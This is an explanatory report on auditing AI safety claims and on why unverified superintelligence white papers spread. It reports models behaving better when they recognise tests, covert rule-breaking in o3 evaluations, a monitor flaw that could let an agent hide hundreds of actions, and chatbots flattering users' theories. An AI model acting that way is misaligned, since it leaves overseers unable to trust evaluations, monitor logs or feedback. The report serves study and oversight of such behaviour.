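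A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. In an earlier joint experiment, the two organisations trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, so part of the improvement may have come from the model behaving better when it knew it was being tested.

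The effect on the arithmetic can be large. If a model recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining tests provide any information. The limit becomes

3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

If a model completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. But if it recognised 90% of those runs as tests, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to about 1%. Testers usually don't know how many tests the model recognised, and if it recognised them all, the clean runs put no limit on its failure rate in real use. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. Testers need tasks that closely resemble real use, or access to the model's internals to check whether it is treating the task as a test.

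Testers can also set up a test wrongly. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed misconfigured evaluations in 2026. A broken tool can make a dangerous model look harmless because the model's actions fail, and a test environment accidentally connected to the internet can allow real harm. Testers can check whether they would detect misbehavior by including a model trained to misbehave in a known way. If they fail to catch it, a clean result for another model is little evidence that the other model is safe.

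### What auditors need to see

An outside auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets the auditor examine. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that seeing only a model's answers isn't enough for a rigorous audit. They recommended access to the model's internal workings and to information about how the developer built and used it. Newer arrangements for auditing inside AI companies also let auditors talk to staff.

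| Access | What an auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask questions and try to provoke failures | That a failure exists, if the auditor finds one |
| Model internals | Retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities, and study its computations | How much it can do at its best, and possibly whether it recognises tests |
| Training records and code | Examine training data, earlier versions, flagged incidents and monitoring software | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the monitors cover real use |
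| Staff and internal messages | Ask what went wrong, what worries people and what the documents omit | Whether the company follows its own rules |

iQ would have trouble offering the second level. Kaplan wants to build the network from existing language models, and a company that rents a commercial model can't open its internals to an auditor. The network's log, however complete, would show only what the agents wrote and did. iQ could avoid this problem by using models with public weights, though they might be less capable.

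OpenAI gave two researchers much deeper access in a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers, one each from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, examined the company's system for monitoring its own agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had to work under escort on OpenAI's devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. One of these could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors.

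An auditor reading only the recorded actions could have missed that flaw. The public still knows little about it, because OpenAI received a 61-page report but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently say what it had removed. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

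### The first embedded assessors

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Separately, OpenAI had said in September that outsiders would be able to evaluate its safety cases at every stage from training to public release, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

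Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to deception. A team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case would need to address similar questions.

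The other three have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to measure deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

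None of the assessors has the access of an ordinary OpenAI employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

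Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so, which at least lets readers know where the gaps are. METR and Redwood didn't have the right to disclose such refusals in the summer.

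The most serious gap, which Zvi identifies in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A model can pass a good test while managers ignore a rule about when to run it. Detecting such a violation requires access to internal messages and freedom to talk to staff, the kinds of access that OpenAI has restricted most.

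Auditors who get more access also have more material to review. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Kaplan's auditors would face the same difficulty with a log of a billion messages a day.

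### Who has to be audited

Most of these audits are voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the audits support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is also voluntary, so it doesn't give auditors the power to demand documents.

Legally binding duties mostly apply to large developers. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act apply to developers that exceed the same revenue threshold and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers that meet only the computing threshold have lighter duties. As passed in 2025, the act requires companies to publish safety frameworks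 and report serious incidents, but doesn't require an outside audit.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission can demand documents from the model's provider, and it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its procedures under the Californian and European rules to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

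A small company that has only a design falls under none of these audit rules. iQ has no public model to evaluate. Reaching California's computing threshold would cost about $140 million, and reaching the EU's about $14 million, assuming $2 an hour for a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Integral AI had raised about $5.5 million in total, and Sapient says it can train its language model for $1,500.

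The exemption is reasonable for a company that has only published an idea, but it could last too long. If iQ built its network from other companies' models, it might never train a large model itself, and laws based on training would focus on its suppliers. Audits under those laws could cover every model without showing what thousands of copies do together. SSI has enough money to exceed the computing thresholds, but if it sells nothing until it reaches superintelligence, it could stay below a revenue threshold until then. A law that counted spending on computing as well as revenue would cover SSI sooner, and one that counted connected agents might cover iQ.

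In the United States, ordinary law still prohibits companies of any size from deceiving customers about what their products do. But courts often treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on, and "world's safest" might count as one. A company would be easier to sue over a false promise to block 99% of forbidden payments.

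## Why unverified white papers circulate widely

No audit rule stops a small company from publishing a bold claim about a design, and the claim can reach millions of people before anyone tests it. Authors can write a polished paper quickly, post it for free and gain from the attention. Checking the paper takes other people's time, and corrections may never reach its first readers. Nobody appears to have studied how designs for superintelligence spread, so the best available evidence comes from research on preprints in general and from the histories of a few AI companies' claims.

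### Cheaper writing

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect machine-assisted writing, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared its word choices with the originals, and looked for the same differences in newer abstracts. After authors began using a language model, their output rose relative to that of similar authors who hadn't, by 36.2% on the repository arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science and law).

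The tools may not have caused all of this increase, because a researcher with several papers to finish has more reason to try a language model and might have posted more papers anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues also left core AI fields out of this comparison to keep the boom in AI research from distorting it, so their figures don't describe AI safety papers directly. But language models have become much better at writing since June 2024, so the effect could well be larger today.

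Kusumegi and colleagues' finding about polished prose matters more to someone reading a white paper. Among preprints written without a language model, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to be published later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among those written with a model's help, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. Promotional language followed the same pattern. Publication within a year or so is a rough measure of quality, but they got the same result from reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to one machine-learning conference.

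Fluent technical prose used to be weak evidence that an author had spent a long time on a subject, and it is now even weaker. A reader impressed by the style of a superintelligence proposal still needs to check its substance.

Forum moderators have had the same problem. In March 2025, LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, adopted a policy on machine-written posts because it was receiving more and more of them. That July, Justis Mills, who gives the forum's users feedback on drafts, wrote an essay for people who believed they had made a breakthrough with a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so someone who spends many hours asking one for its opinion of a new theory may sincerely believe that an expert has checked it. A simple precaution is to paste the theory into a new conversation, present it as a stranger's work and ask for its worst flaw. These accounts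 come from moderators' experience and don't show how many such theories concern superintelligence.

### What hosts check before posting

An author can choose among several places to post a design, and none of them checks whether it would work.

| Host | Who looks at a paper before it appears | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Volunteer specialists | Suitable topic, scholarly form, some originality and interest |
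| Preprints.org | Staff and academic advisers | Basic scientific content and research ethics |
| SSRN | Staff | Scholarly content within the site's subjects |
| Zenodo | Usually nobody, though staff remove spam later | Nothing about quality |
| A company's own website | The company | Whatever the company likes |

arXiv is the strictest of these. Its moderators may decline a research proposal that contains no original research, which could include some designs for superintelligence. They don't carry out peer review, however, and don't give authors feedback.

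Weibing Wang submitted *A Comprehensive Solution for the Safety and Controllability of Artificial Superintelligence* to Preprints.org on 16 December 2024, and the site posted it two days later, which was too soon for anyone to have assessed its 47 safety measures. Preprints.org put a notice above the title saying that the version was not peer-reviewed, but the notice doesn't carry over when someone copies the abstract into a post or asks a chatbot for a summary. Preprints.org and Zenodo also give each paper a DOI, a permanent identifier that journals use too, so an unreviewed proposal can look much like a published article in a list of references.

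Even light screening has become hard to sustain. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. If moderators spent only five minutes on each submission, that month's submissions would take about 3,360 hours, the full-time work of 21 people. Across all repositories, Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, counts 770,405 preprints in 2025, five times as many as in 2016.

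### arXiv's new rules

arXiv has responded with four changes in a year. The first, in October 2025, concerned computer science papers that review other people's work or argue for a position. *Attention Authors* (2025), the repository's notice, requires that a journal or conference accept such papers after peer review before arXiv will consider them. Moderators could previously accept them at their discretion, as HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* explains. arXiv's stated reason was that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". It complained that many of the reviews it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies", 404 Media reported. Authors now have to send proof of acceptance with the paper, according to The Decoder.

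Gault (2026) describes how arXiv then tightened its submission rules. In January 2026 it stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient qualification for new authors, who now need an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. Since 1 October, each person may submit up to two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors was taking a disproportionate amount of moderators' time and delaying everyone else's papers by days or weeks.

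The ban applies only to blatant cases. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", as quoted in CERN Courier (2026). Invented references or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers would qualify. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The Next Web points out that the ban won't catch claims that are plausible but wrong. ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* (2026) notes that arXiv also doesn't ban authors for promoting a discredited theory or arguing illogically.

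So an author could post an invalid proof that a network of agents is safe, with genuine references and tidy formatting, and break none of the new rules. The October 2025 rule is the most likely to affect designs for superintelligence, because many of them argue for an approach without reporting results. The monthly limit would hardly slow a small company. For example, iQ Company could post all ten of its free papers within five months if the moderators accepted them.

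Authors whom arXiv turns away can easily post their work elsewhere. Stanford Digital Repository responded to arXiv's October 2025 rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit their review and position papers there. Authors without a university affiliation can use Zenodo, or viXra, a repository founded in 2009 for authors who dislike arXiv's screening. One independent researcher used Zenodo to post *Open Letter* (2026), a complaint about arXiv's endorsement requirement. Nobody seems to have tracked how much excluded work is posted elsewhere, or how many people read it there.

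### Paying for attention and earning it

A paper on a repository may have no readers, so a company that wants an audience has to promote its work. In December 2025 Integral AI announced its "AGI-capable model" through Business Wire, a service that distributes companies' announcements for a fee. News and finance sites often republish such announcements automatically. In the release, Integral AI called itself "a global leader in the development of embodied AGI", meaning AGI that acts through robots, and said its mission was to give humankind "a true magic wand". On a finance site, the company's description of itself can appear in much the same layout as a reporter's article.

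Independent writers then covered the story. TecnoAndroid published a sceptical article, Danaylov found the claim credible and put it in a headline as a question, and Bloomberg later covered the company's fundraising. Even the sceptical article brought the claim to new readers. None of the three reported an independent test of the model. There is no public count of how many sites republished the release or how many people read it.

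Sapient also issued a press release about HRM, but social media probably did more to spread the news. Posts about the model on X had more than 4 million views and YouTube videos about it had more than 475,000, according to ARC Prize. One person may account for several views, but the totals still suggest a very large audience for a technical paper by a small company. A tiny model with a brain-like design beating OpenAI makes a good story, and it fits into a post more easily than ARC Prize's main finding that an ordinary network of the same size scored nearly as well.

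Journalists can slow the spread of a false claim by testing it, but they often don't have time. When Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B in September 2024, VentureBeat (2024) interviewed him and published his benchmark scores. It later explained that it had attributed the scores to him because it didn't have the time or resources to run its own tests, and because most model developers it had covered had so far been honest.

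VentureBeat disclosed that the developer had supplied the scores, and its policy of publishing such scores before an outside test was reasonable as long as developers were usually right. But readers are likely to remember the scores and forget who supplied them. Waiting for an outside test would have delayed the article by only a few days. However, any outlet that waited would have lost readers to one that didn't, so no single editor has much reason to wait.

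### What companies stand to gain

The companies have documented commercial interests. iQ Company sells consulting, and Integral AI was seeking investment within months of its announcement. Shumer had invested in Glaive, the company whose data he credited for Reflection's performance. VentureBeat reported that he didn't disclose the investment when he released the model, though he said he had mentioned it before.

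The public evidence doesn't establish the companies' motives. iQ may call its designs the world's safest to win clients, and Integral may have chosen its three criteria for AGI because it thought its model could meet them. But Kaplan may also believe that his design is the safest, and people who think they can prevent a catastrophe have a good reason to seek attention even if they expect to earn nothing from it.

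Published safety claims can also be exaggerated even when every developer is honest. Suppose 1,000 developers each have a design with a 20% chance of being safe, and their estimates of that chance average 20%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If only the 20 most confident developers publish, their estimates will all be above about 36%. Readers will see only overconfident papers because the developers with lower estimates didn't publish.

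The terms these papers use also help them circulate. There is no standard test for AGI, so a company that announces it can choose its own. "AGI-capable" is even vaguer, since it could describe a model that has not reached AGI and never will. "Patent pending" sounds official, but it means only that the company has filed an application.

### Who pays for checking

Hahnel, who works on the research repository Figshare, describes a non-physicist who generates a convincing paper on a new theory of gravity and invites physicists to say whether it is right. Hahnel calls this invitation "a request for work". The physicists have to check the mathematics, the references and the fit with known observations, which takes far longer than producing the paper did, and the author can generate another twenty in the meantime.

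Testing a released model can take a lot of work even when the computing is cheap. The computing for ARC Prize's two tests of HRM on hidden puzzles cost about $350 in total, but ARC Prize had spent years developing the puzzles and also needed a skilled researcher to work out which parts of the model mattered. In the Reflection case, Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of the computing company Hyperbolic Labs, spent a weekend trying to host the model and find the supposed errors. He later complained to Shumer about the time, energy and computing power his company had used.

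A simple calculation shows how this affects an author who cares only about money. Let *G* be what the author gains from a bold claim, *q* the chance that someone checks it and finds it false, and *L* what the author loses if that happens. Making the claim pays whenever

*G* > *qL*

If *q* is 1%, the loss would have to be more than 100 times the gain to deter the author. A claim that brought in $20,000 of consulting work would be worth making unless a refutation cost the author over $2 million. Most people also care about their reputations, and many wouldn't publish something they believed to be false for any amount of money. For the rest, raising *q* from 1% to 20% would reduce the necessary loss from $2 million to $100,000.

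At present, testers choose what to check largely by how much attention the claims attract. ARC Prize says it decided to test HRM because the approach was new and popular. This is a sensible use of a small budget, since a false claim does more harm if many people believe it. But it also means that a widely shared claim has usually done most of its spreading before testing begins, and that an obscure one may never be tested.

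Hahnel cites the economist Lionel Page's argument that AI will also make technical feedback fast and inexpensive, so authors can get it while they are still writing. This would help catch algebra errors and missing references, but would help less with a design for superintelligence, where the important questions are often what the author has left out and whether the assumptions hold in the real world. An AI reviewer could at least flag the missing voting rule.

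### Slow corrections and long silences

The three companies' claims had very different fates, which depended heavily on what each company had released.

| Claim | What outsiders could run | Time until the first independent results |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B (September 2024) | The model's weights | A few days |
| HRM (June 2025) | The model's code | About two months |
| Integral AI's model (December 2025) | Nothing | None known after almost a year |

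Shumer announced his model on a Thursday. By the weekend outsiders were reporting that they couldn't reproduce its scores, and he apologised the following Tuesday, according to VentureBeat. Integral AI has had no similar embarrassment because it has given outsiders nothing to test. Ranking companies by how rarely others have refuted them would put Integral above Sapient, even though Sapient took the greater risk and ARC Prize confirmed most of its score.

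A refutation may also fail to reach the people who saw the claim. Three months after ARC Prize published its analysis, one of Sapient's founders was still crediting HRM's architecture. Nobody has published figures on how many people saw the analysis, so its reach can't be compared with HRM's 4 million views.

Research on other subjects suggests that the gap could be large. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy studied failed replications of papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. After the failures became public, only 12% of new papers citing the original findings mentioned that they had failed to replicate. Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues found in 2018 that true news stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people on Twitter. Neither study covered AI companies, and the Twitter study compared true and false stories,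 not claims and their corrections. Still, scholars are supposed to look up earlier work before citing it, so people who share posts about AI are unlikely to do better.

Most proposals go unrefuted because nobody examines them. Suppose a reader thinks a design has a 10% chance of being sound, specialists examine 1% of such designs, and they find the flaw in 80% of the flawed designs they examine. A flawed design then goes unrefuted 99.2% of the time, so learning that nobody has refuted this one should raise the reader's estimate to only about 10.1%. If specialists examined 95% of designs, a flawed one would go unrefuted just 24% of the time, and the lack of a refutation would raise the estimate to about 32%.

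Two years without a published rebuttal is therefore almost no evidence for Kaplan's white paper. It is not evidence against the paper either, because specialists may have ignored a good idea along with the bad ones.

### The case for open circulation

Stricter gatekeeping would reduce the number of bad papers, but it would also exclude some good ones. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Mathematicians spent about three years checking it and found it correct. Perelman's existing reputation among specialists helped him find readers. ARC Prize has also confirmed claims by small AI companies, including Poetiq's score and most of HRM's.

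Outsiders have fewer ways to get their work considered. A newcomer may not know anyone who can endorse a first paper on arXiv. *Open Letter* describes a request to arXiv for a disability accommodation, to which arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives one side of a single dispute, but it shows how a rule aimed at spam can also block someone with only one paper to submit.

Language models have also made papers easier to write. Kusumegi and colleagues found that output rose more among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (43.0% to 89.3%, depending on the repository) than among authors with European names in English-speaking countries (23.7% to 46.2%). The most likely explanation is that the tools save the most time for people writing in a second language. Some of the extra papers must be good work that would otherwise have taken much longer to appear. Kusumegi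 and colleagues also warn that editors who can no longer tell much about a paper from its prose may rely more on the author's institution. Readers with the same habit would favour a start-up whose founders came from Google over an unknown researcher with a better argument.

Avasthi (2026), a cell biologist who advocates open science, objects that arXiv's monthly submission limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteers can spare. Someone whose software runs analyses overnight may have three good results in a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half an author's allowance. Boboris concedes part of the objection by calling the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out better procedures.

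Hahnel uses a thought experiment to argue for publishing more. If 1,000 papers contain 100 useful ones and 100,000 papers contain 1,000, the larger set has lower average quality but ten times as many useful papers. However, if checking a paper takes ten hours, finding each useful one takes an average of 100 hours in the smaller set and 1,000 hours in the larger. Science would benefit from the extra papers only if someone was willing to do that checking or could automate it.

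Some fields can automate verification. Hahnel's example is FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposed mathematical constructions and a program scored each one. Most of the proposals could be useless because the program discarded the bad ones automatically. No program can score designs for safe superintelligence, so each new design adds to the work of the few people qualified to judge it.

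A company could open its white paper with half a page stating which parts of the design exist, who outside the company has tested them, what the company sells, and which objection it finds hardest to answer. This would take an afternoon to write and would let readers decide much sooner whether the rest deserved their time.
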